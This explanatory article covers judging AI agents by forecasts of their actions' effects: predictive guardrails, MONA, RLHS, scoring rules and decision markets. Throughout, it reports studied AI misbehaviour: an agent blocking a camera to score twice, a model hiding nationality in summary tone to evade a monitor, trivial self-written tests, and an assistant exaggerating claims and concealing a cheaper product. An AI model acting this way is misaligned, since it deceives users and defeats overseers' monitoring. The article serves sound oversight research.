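# Forecasting the consequences of AI actions instead of observing them

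## Judging an action by its predicted effects

People who supervise an AI system usually judge its work by what happens afterwards. For example, they run the program it wrote or check whether customers complained. They could instead judge an action by a forecast of its effects, made before the action runs or at least before its results are known. AI researchers have proposed this for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by running commands, sending messages or operating other software. Economists earlier proposed something similar for companies and governments.

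The arrangement involves an agent whose actions are judged, an overseer that allows, blocks or rewards those actions, and a forecaster that predicts their effects. The overseer can be a person, a group or a system. The forecaster can be another AI model, a person, a market or the agent itself.

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives log cleaning as an example of an action that seems reasonable at the time but prevents later audits from tracing what happened. Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers. A disk is nearly full, and the agent asks to delete all logs more than ninety days old. Logs are the files in which a server records who connected and what they did. The deletion frees space, every service keeps running, and any check the overseer makes that afternoon finds no problem. Seven months later, an auditor asks who opened a set of customer records in the spring, and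 nobody can find out because the logs were deleted.

### Why observing the effects may fail

The obvious problem is the delay. By the time of the audit, the agent may have deleted logs on every other server too, and an overseer who wanted to train it on the outcome would have had to wait seven months.

Some effects also cannot be undone. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that sets up a Python project by changing the Python version of the whole machine instead of creating a separate environment. The project runs, but the change breaks package managers and services that relied on the old version, and repair can require reinstalling the system. *R-WoM* (2025), a paper on agents that operate computers, argues for simulating outcomes first because many actions are irreversible or hard to undo, which makes learning by trial and error infeasible.

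In other settings, a bad trial does no damage, and the only objection to running it is the time it takes. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language models that predict the effects of actions, describes agents that design machine learning systems, where each training run takes hours. One such agent, FOREAGENT, predicts which of two candidate solutions will perform better and runs only that one if its confidence is high enough.

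The agent may also influence what the overseer sees. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a small grid world in which an agent earns reward for moving a block to a goal while a camera watches. Ordinary training led the agent to an undesired strategy of blocking the camera and then scoring twice. Waiting longer does not help, because the observation itself is wrong. Deleting the server logs is a milder case, since the deleted files are part of the evidence the overseer would later use to judge the agent. A forecast that ignores later observations removes the agent's incentive to tamper with them, but it gives the agent a reason to influence the forecaster, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge of their own method.

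### Blocking, rewarding and ranking

An overseer can use a predictive guardrail, which forecasts an action's effects and can block the action before it runs. In SAFEPRED, a language model predicts how a proposed action will immediately change the screen and how it will later affect the task. The model compares both predictions with a list of safety policies, and a fixed rule turns the predicted violations into a risk score. The action may run if its score is at or below a threshold. If no proposed action passes, the agent receives an explanation of the predicted risk and tries again. The agent in the log example might then suggest compressing the old files and moving them to cheaper storage.

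Forecasts can also supply the reward in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning an agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training favours whatever leads to a high total of present and future reward. Later events therefore shape what the agent learns. Farquhar and colleagues cut that link by having the agent maximize, at each step, only the sum

r^I + r^A

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A, the approval reward, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Deleting the logs might earn +1 for the free disk space and −3 for the audit trouble that the overseer foresees. The total of −2 teaches the agent to avoid the deletion even if no audit has ever taken place. The approval can come from hand-written rules, human judgement or another AI model, but it must not depend on observing what the action led to.

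A third use is to rank plans. The overseer, or the agent itself, lists several ways to free disk space, gets a forecast for each and picks the best. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* distinguishes this from checking a single action, and describes a further variant: sending the whole set back for revision when every plan is poor.

Different forecasting errors matter for each of these uses. Suppose the true risk of a failed audit within a year is 30% if the agent deletes the logs, 6% if it moves them to cheap storage and 5% if the company buys a bigger disk, but the forecaster predicts half the true risk in each case. The ranking stays correct, but a guardrail that blocks any action with a predicted risk above 20% would allow the deletion, because its predicted risk is only 15%. Training uses the same forecaster many thousands of times and reinforces any action that the forecaster consistently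 overrates.

### Where the forecasts come from

The possible sources differ in cost and in how much the overseer has to take on trust.

- The overseer, or an expert whom the overseer consults, can estimate the effects directly.
- A separate predictive model can compute the probability that a proposed action causes a given harm, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose.
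- A simulator can play the action out on a copy of the environment, and a world model, which learns to predict the next state or the later effects of an action, can stand in where no simulator exists.
- Records of past actions show how similar ones turned out, and off-policy evaluation uses them to estimate how a different way of choosing actions would have performed.
- A prediction market lets people trade on the outcome and yields a price that serves as a probability.
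- The agent can say what it expects its own action to do, which is cheap but relies on the party under judgement.

An overseer can combine these. A guardrail needs an estimate quickly because the agent is waiting. But for approval rewards, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that prediction markets, forecasting tournaments and even entire research projects could supply the estimate, since training on stored data can be delayed until it is ready.

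### Horizons and scoring rules

A forecast can be checked if it specifies the action, the outcome and the horizon, which is how far ahead it reaches in time or in steps. An example is "If we delete the logs, there is a 30% probability that an audit fails within twelve months because they are missing." "Deleting the logs may cause problems" is too vague to check. The horizon can decide whether an action is judged safe, since the risk from this deletion is close to zero over one week. It therefore matters what "long-term" means. The long-term prediction in SAFEPRED mostly concerns progress on the agent's current task, so it would account for an audit months after the task ended only if the safety policies covered that risk.

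Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the standard definition of a good rule. A rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. A rule that pays every forecaster $5 whatever happens is proper, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, but it is not strictly proper and gives nobody a reason to be accurate.

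The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It measures error, so lower scores are better. For example, a forecaster who believes that the risk of a failed audit is 30% could report 30% honestly or report 10% to please whoever wants the disk space, and the Brier score can be used to compare the two reports.

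| Report | Score if the audit fails | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 |
| 10% (shaded) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25 |

The shaded report scores better if the audit goes well, which is the more likely outcome, but it scores worse on average. For a true belief q, the expected score of a report p is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when p = q. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, uses this result to justify scoring them this way.

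Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and x, an honest report of 30% would have an average penalty of 0.42 and a report of 0% only 0.30, so the forecaster would have an incentive to deny the risk altogether. The Brier score has a different weakness. It barely penalizes slight shading, because the added penalty grows with the square of the distance from the honest report. Shading by twenty percentage points adds 0.04 to the average penalty, but shading by two points adds only 0.0004, which a forecaster with even a small outside interest in the decision may be willing to accept.

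### Prediction markets and decision markets

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. If the contract on a failed audit costs 30 cents, someone who thinks the risk is 40% expects to gain 10 cents by buying it. Such purchases push the price up, and the current price serves as the market's probability of the event.

Few people would trade on one company's server logs, and a market with hardly any traders may yield no information. Hanson's *Conditional Markets* proposes market scoring rules to solve this problem. The market opens with some probability, anyone may change it, and each forecaster receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. If the score is the negative of the Brier score, a forecaster who lowers the probability that an audit fails from 50% to 30% gains 0.16 if the audit goes well and loses 0.24 if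 it fails. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% has an expected gain of 0.04. This works with only one informed person, but somebody has to fund the payments.

The overseer needs to know the probability of a failed audit if the company deletes the logs and the probability if it keeps them, not just the overall probability. *Policy Markets*, by the economist Robin Hanson, described two ways to get these probabilities from trading. In one, traders bet on the outcome, and the market cancels the bets if the company does not take the specified action. In the other, they trade four assets, one for each combination of action and outcome, and each asset is worth $1 if its combination occurs. Hanson's example was a war and the re-election of President Clinton. For the logs, the prices might be as follows.

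| | Audit fails | Audit does not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company deletes the logs | $0.12 | $0.28 | $0.40 |
| Company keeps the logs | $0.03 | $0.57 | $0.60 |

Dividing a cell by its row total gives a conditional forecast. The probability of a failed audit is 0.12 / 0.40 = 30% given that the company deletes the logs, and 0.03 / 0.60 = 5% given that it keeps them. The traders also forecast the decision itself, putting the chance of deletion at 40%.

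A decision market consists of such conditional markets, one for each available action, and a rule for choosing an action from their prices. The simplest rule, which *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) calls MAX, takes the action with the highest predicted probability of the desired outcome. Here it would keep the logs, because the predicted probability is 95% for that action and 70% for the alternative. It would do so even if the disk then filled up and stopped the company's website, unless the overseer's definition of the desired outcome ruled that out. Only the market for the chosen action reaches a result. The others are void, so a forecaster can make a false forecast about a rejected action without losing anything.

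### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast, usually written P(Y given A), is the probability of outcome Y given that someone takes action A. It describes the cases in which A happens, for whatever reasons. A causal forecast is the probability of Y if someone imposed A regardless of those reasons. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(Y given do(A)) for it.

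The probability of an outcome Y given that an action A was taken, P(Y given A), can differ greatly from the probability of Y if A were imposed, P(Y given do(A)). Suppose that half of a company's servers hold customer records and half are test machines that nobody audits. Deleting old logs (A) leads to a failed audit (Y) on 60% of the customer servers and on none of the test machines. The administrators roughly know this, and nine out of ten of their past deletions were on test machines. A forecaster who counts what followed those deletions finds P(Y given A) = 0.1 × 60% = 6%. If an agent deleted logs on servers without regard to their type, the figure would be P(Y given do(A)) = 0.5 × 60% = 30%. The gap is a selection effect. Market prices can contain one too, because traders may expect the deciders to act on information that the traders lack. An overseer deciding whether to permit an action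 needs the causal figure, P(Y given do(A)).

### Origins of the idea

Hanson first posted his proposal for decision markets on 25 April 1996, though Chen, Kash and their co-authors credit a 1999 paper of his with introducing such markets. In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson describes the proposal as a combination of two older ideas, that speculative markets are good at gathering scattered information and that information is valuable mainly when it informs a particular decision. Organisations were slow to try it, which Hanson attributes to the politics of their internal decision making. Some trials have begun only in the last few years.

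AI safety researchers came to forecasting through a different question: whether a powerful system could be useful without acting. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) examined an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but would remain potentially dangerous. One reason is that its answers can influence people.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a system meant to have no motive to influence outcomes through its predictions. Usually, people read its answer after it has shut down, and it receives no reward. On a few random occasions, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic process waits for the real outcome and rewards the system using a proper scoring rule. The system therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, which can differ from what happens when people do.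 In a small experiment with 26 fictional companies, publishing a profit forecast changed the profit. One company would have earned 6 without a published forecast, but earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6 was published. The system's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but stayed above zero for published ones.

The "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Cohen and their co-authors described in 2025 continues this line, now using forecasts to check other agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, a model whose training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. When used as a guardrail, the model estimates how much a proposed action would raise the probability of specific harms compared with not acting, and the system blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. The paper's safety argument addresses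 hidden goals in the predictor but not mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so such a predictor could still approve the log deletion if nothing in its data linked old logs to audits.

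## Deciding whether to score an AI on forecasts or on observed outcomes

An overseer who trains an agent must decide whether to base the reward on an action's observed outcome or on someone's forecast of it. Two methods from 2025 take different approaches. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), from Google DeepMind, trains agents on approval rewards that leave out later outcomes, because an agent can learn to manipulate those outcomes. RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), from Princeton University, shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they give feedback, because an agent can learn to manipulate their expectations.

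### Rewarding one step at a time

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step hacks, such as telling users what they want to hear, from multi-step hacks, which require at least two steps that would not increase the reward separately. Blocking the camera in their grid world is part of a multi-step hack because it earns no reward until the agent pushes a second box into the hole.

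Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximize the expected value of

r_i + γ r_{i+1} + γ² r_{i+2} + …

where γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA sets γ to zero and adds the overseer's approval, so the action only has to maximize r_i^I + r_i^A.

In the grid world, each box in the hole earns 1 and each step costs 0.01. Suppose the intended solution puts one box in the hole in 6 steps, while the hack blocks the camera and puts in two boxes in 15 steps. The intended solution earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 and the hack earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so ordinary training without discounting favours the hack. Under MONA, the reward for the push that blocks the camera is −0.01 plus the overseer's approval. An overseer who wants only one box in the hole has no reason to approve that push, and the later reward for the second box does not count towards it.

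Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this in Theorem 3.1. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could earn more reward by controlling that variable. They find these incentives by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each variable to everything it directly affects. The agent has a control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from its action through that variable to a reward that counts in training.

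In ordinary training, an action a_i affects the state s_i that it leads to, s_i affects the next state s_{i+1}, and so on until the task ends. Each of these states affects a reward that counts, so the agent has a control incentive on all of them. For the action a_i, MONA counts only the rewards r_i^I and r_i^A, which depend on s_i but not on any later state. The agent can therefore gain by controlling the state its action leads to and the two rewards for that step, but not by controlling anything that happens later.

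The proof works only if approval does not depend on later events. If the overseer looks at s_{i+1} before approving a_i, the diagram gains an arrow from s_{i+1} to r_i^A, and the incentive to control s_{i+1} returns.

Even when the proof holds, the agent still has an incentive to control the approval, and the theorem does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent may take the first step of a hack because that step looks good on its own, and then be in a position to complete it. In a post about the work, Farquhar and colleagues add that an agent may have goals that differ from its reward and may commit its future steps to them.

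### Three experiments with MONA

To isolate the effect of short-sighted training, Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same rewards in each of three environments. The only difference was whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first environment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the code earned reward for the share of tests it passed. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was writing the same easy test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher rewards, but MONA produced better code, as measured by separate tests not used in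 training. The setting was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. They believe this affected what it learned.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made the loan decision from its own rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model made near-perfect decisions and received almost no penalties. It had hidden the nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, this model's score fell sharply.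 The model trained with MONA reached about 70%, the best possible result without nationality, and the swap made no difference to its score.

The monitor may not have taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began, so removing the monitor might not prevent the problem.

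In the camera grid world, agents learned to block the camera if training let them plan far enough ahead, but the agent trained with MONA did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for neural-network agents. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. MONA also corrected an agent that began by hacking every time, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

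### How much foresight the approval needs

The approval in these experiments was often crude. The judge of the programming tests did not assess coverage, and the loan monitor checked only for nationality. Farquhar and colleagues varied the quality of foresight in the grid world by calculating ideal approval and adding random noise to it. The fully short-sighted agent did the intended task less consistently as the noise increased.

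The agent can also plan a few steps ahead, maximizing its rewards over those steps plus the overseer's approval of where it ends up. Even when the approval was very noisy, some planning lengths led to good performance without hacking. But the researchers could find those lengths because they could recognize hacking in the grid world. An overseer who needs MONA because hacks are hard to detect would have to guess which length to use.

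Training on approval can also produce an agent that outperforms the person who supplies it. Suppose the approval for each action equals the total reward an expert would earn from the resulting state onward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained perfectly on this approval does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it picks the best next step instead of copying the expert's choice. It is harder to say whether an overseer much weaker than the agent can supply useful approval.

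Heath replaced the ideal approval with two small classifiers, one predicting the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. The reward was the first probability minus the second. The best run showed no hacking, but it achieved the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the result gives little evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Training a classifier to predict hacking also requires examples that someone has recognized as hacking, and these may be unavailable in the cases MONA is meant for.

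### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer could judge an action by letting another system finish the task and observing the result, instead of asking for an opinion about the action. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent was still optimizing a single step and could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions. The multi-step hack returned anyway, because the agent learned to influence the fixed copy by hiding the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary.

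Farquhar and colleagues rank ways to produce approval by how much they depend on outcomes, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how much the action would help if the overseer completed the task.
2. The overseer predicts how much it would help if the agent continued.
3. A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the prediction.
4. The overseer completes the task in a simulator and uses the result.
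5. The agent completes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent completes the task in the real world, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The main MONA experiments with language models used the second approach. The first is safer but more restrictive, because people can often judge plans they could not have devised or carried out.

Prediction markets could lead an overseer to reinforce a reward hack. In the loan example, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without understanding why the price was high. Accurate forecasts of the reward do not help if the reward itself is flawed, so the overseer needs forecasts of something that matters directly, and needs to understand why a forecast is favourable.

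### What MONA gives up

The restriction that prevents incomprehensible hacks also prevents good strategies that the overseer cannot understand in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. Giving up such strategies makes little sense in Go, where the rules define winning perfectly, but it is easier to justify when a high reward could come from either an excellent strategy or an undetected hack. The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, whose hacks developers could still detect and correct.

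MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming environment, the model could write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. A chatbot can gain approval with a single flattering response. Farquhar and colleagues leave these hacks to other methods, arguing that they are usually easier to detect and limited in their effects, provided that each step is small.

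### Human feedback as a forecast

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate responses and training favours the kinds they prefer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that such feedback often contains a forecast. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a conversation has not yet used the television it recommended, so the rating depends on how good they expect the television to be. The assistant can raise that expectation by exaggerating.

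Liang and colleagues define U(s) as the total benefit a person can expect if the true state of the world is s, with later benefits discounted.

- **Foresight value:** the average of U(s) over the states that the person believes possible after talking to the AI.
- **Hindsight value:** the average of U(s) over the states that a world model considers possible.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and buying one is worth 1 if it has this feature and −1 if it doesn't. The true probability that a certain set has it is 20%, but the assistant convinces the customer that it is 90%. The foresight value of buying is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the world model puts the probability at 40%, the hindsight value is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so persuading the customer to buy scores lower than letting the customer leave with nothing, which scores 0. The world model is also wrong, since the correct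 value is −0.6, but the assistant's claim doesn't affect that error as long as the conversation is not part of the world model's input.

For the world model to remove the incentive to exaggerate, its mistakes must be independent of what the agent says. It does not need to be perfect, or even better than the agent. Liang and colleagues use a language model as the world model and keep its mistakes independent by leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

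### How RLHS works and what it achieved

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on shopping assistants built from small language models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback. The assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them.

The customer asked about a required feature and then chose a product or left without buying. The simulator then revealed whether the chosen product met the requirement. The evaluator waited for this result before judging whether this visit or one to another shop was better. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training, then measured the customers' satisfaction and "true utility". True utility is 0 for a customer who buys nothing and −1 for one whose purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable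 product divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 gets 0.77.

The table gives results for one small model, Llama-2-7B, trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Satisfaction ranges from −1 to 1.

| Feedback based on | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
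| Outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Immediate feedback produced an assistant that customers loved but that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. Using simulated outcomes instead made average utility positive, though still far below the maximum of 1. Simulating the outcomes with the assistant's own model was less accurate but still achieved about 93% of the improvement, so an overseer may not need a simulator more capable than the agent. The same pattern appeared in restaurant recommendations and course advice.

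Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people to shop with assistants based on another small model, Llama-3-8B. Half used an assistant trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with simulated hindsight. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after the conversation, and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. They could then return the purchase, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

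| Training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally. Rating the conversations more carefully might not have helped, because they lacked the facts they needed. However, the study took about five minutes, and no participant had to keep a bad television. The outcome was also easy to simulate because it depended on a listed product feature. The experiments do not show that a language model could simulate the effects of a medical treatment or a change to a company's servers well enough to train an agent.

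### Where simulated hindsight can fail

The agent can still influence the evaluator if the simulated outcome leaves out something important. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had such racks, one at $950 and one at $770. The assistant trained with simulated hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. The outcome looked good because the dishwasher had the required racks. The customer received no information about the other dishwashers, so they could not discover that the assistant had concealed a cheaper one.

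The evaluator in RLHS considers both the conversation and the outcome, so it can penalize a lie that did no harm. But the AI's charm in the conversation can still influence the rating somewhat. An overseer can reduce this influence by asking the evaluator specific questions about the outcome, such as whether the customer overpaid, before showing it the conversation.

A simulation can also end too soon. Liang and colleagues show that if the reward at each step varies within a range R, stopping after N steps changes the comparison between two options by at most

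γ^(N+1) R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is 9 for N = 0, about 1.1 for N = 20 and about 0.05 for N = 50. It shrinks quickly partly because the formula gives distant events little weight. If each step is a week, an audit that fails after thirty weeks counts only 4% as much as one that fails now. An overseer who cares equally about both failures must simulate far enough to include the later one and give it enough weight.

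Farquhar and colleagues object more generally to using hindsight. They cite their loan experiment, in which the agent learned to influence the system that completed the task. RLHS allows similar influence, because the simulated customer reads the assistant's messages before choosing. Hiding the conversation from the simulator prevents the assistant's messages from improving the outcome of a given choice, but they can still influence the choice itself. If the measure of success is flawed, the assistant may learn to steer customers towards purchases that exploit the flaw. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to use foresight and deal with flattery separately.

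Later work has looked for feedback that takes less computing power. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues trained simulated users on records of real conversations (*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, 2026). After each turn, these simulated users produce private thoughts and a rating of the assistant. Training an assistant on their ratings worked as well as using a separate AI judge and required less than half the computing power. But these ratings are given during the conversation, before the user has experienced the consequences, so an assistant might still earn high ratings by raising false expectations.

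*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a real user's next message to correct the model. If the user complains that an answer ignored an instruction, the model recalculates how likely each word of its answer is, given the complaint. Words that become less likely were probably part of the problem. This method uses an observed outcome, but it looks only one message ahead. It can correct an assistant that ignored a request for a yes-or-no answer, but not one that lied about a television if the customer still believes the lie.

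### Choosing the channel that the agent can influence less

An overseer can choose between these approaches by asking whether the agent has more influence over the observed outcomes or over the forecasts that would replace them. A shopping assistant can strongly influence what a customer expects but not whether a television has 8K resolution, so feedback should wait for the outcome or use an independent simulation. The programming agent can influence its observed score because it writes the tests, so judging the tests in advance is safer than using the result. If the outcome could be disastrous or would come too late, the overseer has to rely on a forecast either way and should focus on protecting it from the agent's influence.

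That protection starts with the forecaster's inputs. In the server example, the forecaster needs the exact deletion command, a list of the affected files and the company's rules for keeping records, but not the agent's assurance that nobody will miss the logs. Farquhar and colleagues allow agents to explain their actions to the overseer but note that this can make single-step hacking more likely. An overseer who needs an explanation could have someone check its factual claims and pass on only the correct ones. Removing the agent's conversation from the forecaster's inputs may not be enough, because the agent may also write documents or change records that the forecaster later reads.

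The choice can differ between effects of the same action. One reply to the post by Farquhar and colleagues, about agents that operate computers, recommends letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action. If the agent clicks the wrong link, the overseer can see the wrong page and approve a click on the back button. The overseer can then use forecasts for later effects, where the agent has more opportunity to interfere.

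Where the agent's influence is hard to judge, the overseer can run a trial that trains an agent on one kind of score and checks it against a measure not used in training. The researchers did this with separate programming tests and with true utility. If the training score rises while the independent measure falls, the agent is probably learning to influence the score. For the server agent, a company could run mock audits on a few machines and compare the results with the approval the agent's deletions received.

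## Choosing a forecaster: how capable must it be?

Even an honest forecaster can't warn an overseer about effects it can't foresee, including effects that a plan depends on. Suppose the server agent has read the source code of the company's backup program. The program compares old logs to work out which files have changed, so without them it will find no changes and copy nothing. The forecaster has read the company's record-keeping rules but not the code. It puts the risk of a failed backup in the next month at 1%, although anyone who had read the code would put it at 90%.

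A more capable forecaster might have found the problem. But a forecaster that understands everything the agent understands is roughly as powerful as the agent. The overseer wanted a forecaster because the agent's own account was not reliable enough, and would then need a reason to trust one powerful system more than the other.

### The case for matching the agent

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses the term "informed oversight" for the problem of ensuring that whoever evaluates an agent knows what the agent knows about its own action. If the evaluator knows less, the agent can choose an action because of an effect the evaluator would object to, and still receive a high reward.

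It can be easier for a forecaster to match an AI's knowledge than its skill. No person could fit a line to a million data points by hand, but anyone who reads the slope and intercept computed by a statistics program knows everything the program learned from the data. Nobody can find out what a large neural network has learned so easily.

Christiano calls information inaccessible if people cannot check it directly and cannot get it from a model trained on things they can check. For example, people can check what a bank statement will show, but it is harder to check whether the money is really there. Long-term forecasts could be accessible or inaccessible. A model that learns to predict the next hour or day might also predict the next year well, but Christiano wrote that he did not know whether it would.

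Inaccessible questions also make it hard to train an honest forecaster. Suppose the question is whether an action will let someone copy customer records without leaving a trace. If nobody can ever find out what happened, a forecaster that reports whatever its trainers will find convincing can get the same reward as one that reports its actual prediction. Training then doesn't favor the honest forecaster, so even a forecaster that can predict the outcome may not report its prediction.

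AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder, is the usual example of how large the gap in knowledge between an AI and its overseer can become. Farquhar and colleagues write that a human overseer could not have predicted how good the move was. They take AlphaGo as evidence that reinforcement learning will find strategies that experts cannot understand.

Go players and commentators have tried to explain what the experts missed. One participant in *What was so great about Move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says that professionals rarely reach such positions because they stop searching at the first "obviously bad" move, and the path includes a few of these before the benefit appears. A 2016 commentary from the Future of Life Institute adds that AlphaGo maximized its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so people who judged it by the size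 of its lead could not see how strong it was.

The experts in this case underrated a good move, but the same habits could also make a forecaster miss harm. If it stops examining a plan at a step that looks harmless, it will miss damage that occurs three steps later.

### Reasons to trust a forecaster of equal ability

A forecaster can be as capable as the agent but trained differently. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that prediction is a simple objective, so training is more likely to produce a system that really pursues it than one that pursues most other goals. The predictor they have in mind makes each prediction as accurate as possible and does not try to make later events easier to predict. It has no stake in whether the overseer allows the action.

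Hubinger and colleagues also point out that if developers know only that they trained a model to predict, they cannot safely use it for anything, because it could behave in any way on unfamiliar inputs. A novel action by a powerful agent is an unfamiliar input. Even a predictor that works as intended can produce dangerous text if the most likely source of that text is another AI. For example, if an overseer asks for next year's report on the agent's performance and the predictor expects the agent to write it, the overseer will receive the agent's own version of events. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer to ask for predictions of what people would write without help from AI.

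How separate the forecaster is from the agent also matters. If a company builds both from the same base model, they may share blind spots and any unwanted goals the base model already had.

### Making do with a weaker forecaster

An overseer may not need a forecaster that matches the agent in everything. One option is to forecast only a defined class of harm. A Go novice who could not tell whether Move 37 would win could still confirm that it was legal. Similarly, a forecaster for the server agent could estimate only the risk that a plan destroys required records, stops a service or gives outsiders access, without judging whether the plan is clever. Guardrails that run on small models depend on narrowing the forecast in this way.

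The restriction shortens the list of questions, but each one can still be hard to answer. "Loss of data" covers the failed backup, but the forecaster still misses it because it has not read the code. A rule against permanent deletion without a copy would have caught the problem without any foresight. Harms that nobody put on the list also go unforecast. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured numbers. The company would use up everything it could not measure, including its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code.

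The forecaster can also use more time and computing power on each action than the agent did. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives an idea of how much this helps. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, where AI programs (bots) forecast public events, the prizewinners made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with 7 for the others. The best five bots scored 5 to 11 points per question more than a plain version of the same model. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so careful research and checking were equivalent to six to twelve months of model progress.

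On questions like these, an overseer could therefore use a trusted model from last year that does research and still forecast about as well as a newer model that answers quickly. This advantage disappears if the agent does the same research. The kind of extra effort also matters, since reading the backup program once would help more than asking the same uninformed model 28 times.

Letting the forecaster see the agent's reasoning would pass on some of that missing knowledge. An agent that wrote "the backup program will skip these files" would have made the forecaster's job easy. But the reasoning may be incomplete or written to persuade, and a plausible explanation may not be the real reason. A participant in the LessWrong discussion calls the existing explanations of Move 37 "just-so" stories made up afterwards, and expects stronger Go programs to overturn them.

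### The good plans that caution refuses

The forecaster must still be capable even if it can refuse any action whose consequences it cannot predict. Refusing these actions avoids approving them by mistake, but every action has some consequences that nobody has thought of, alongside those the overseer understands, so the forecaster would have to refuse everything.

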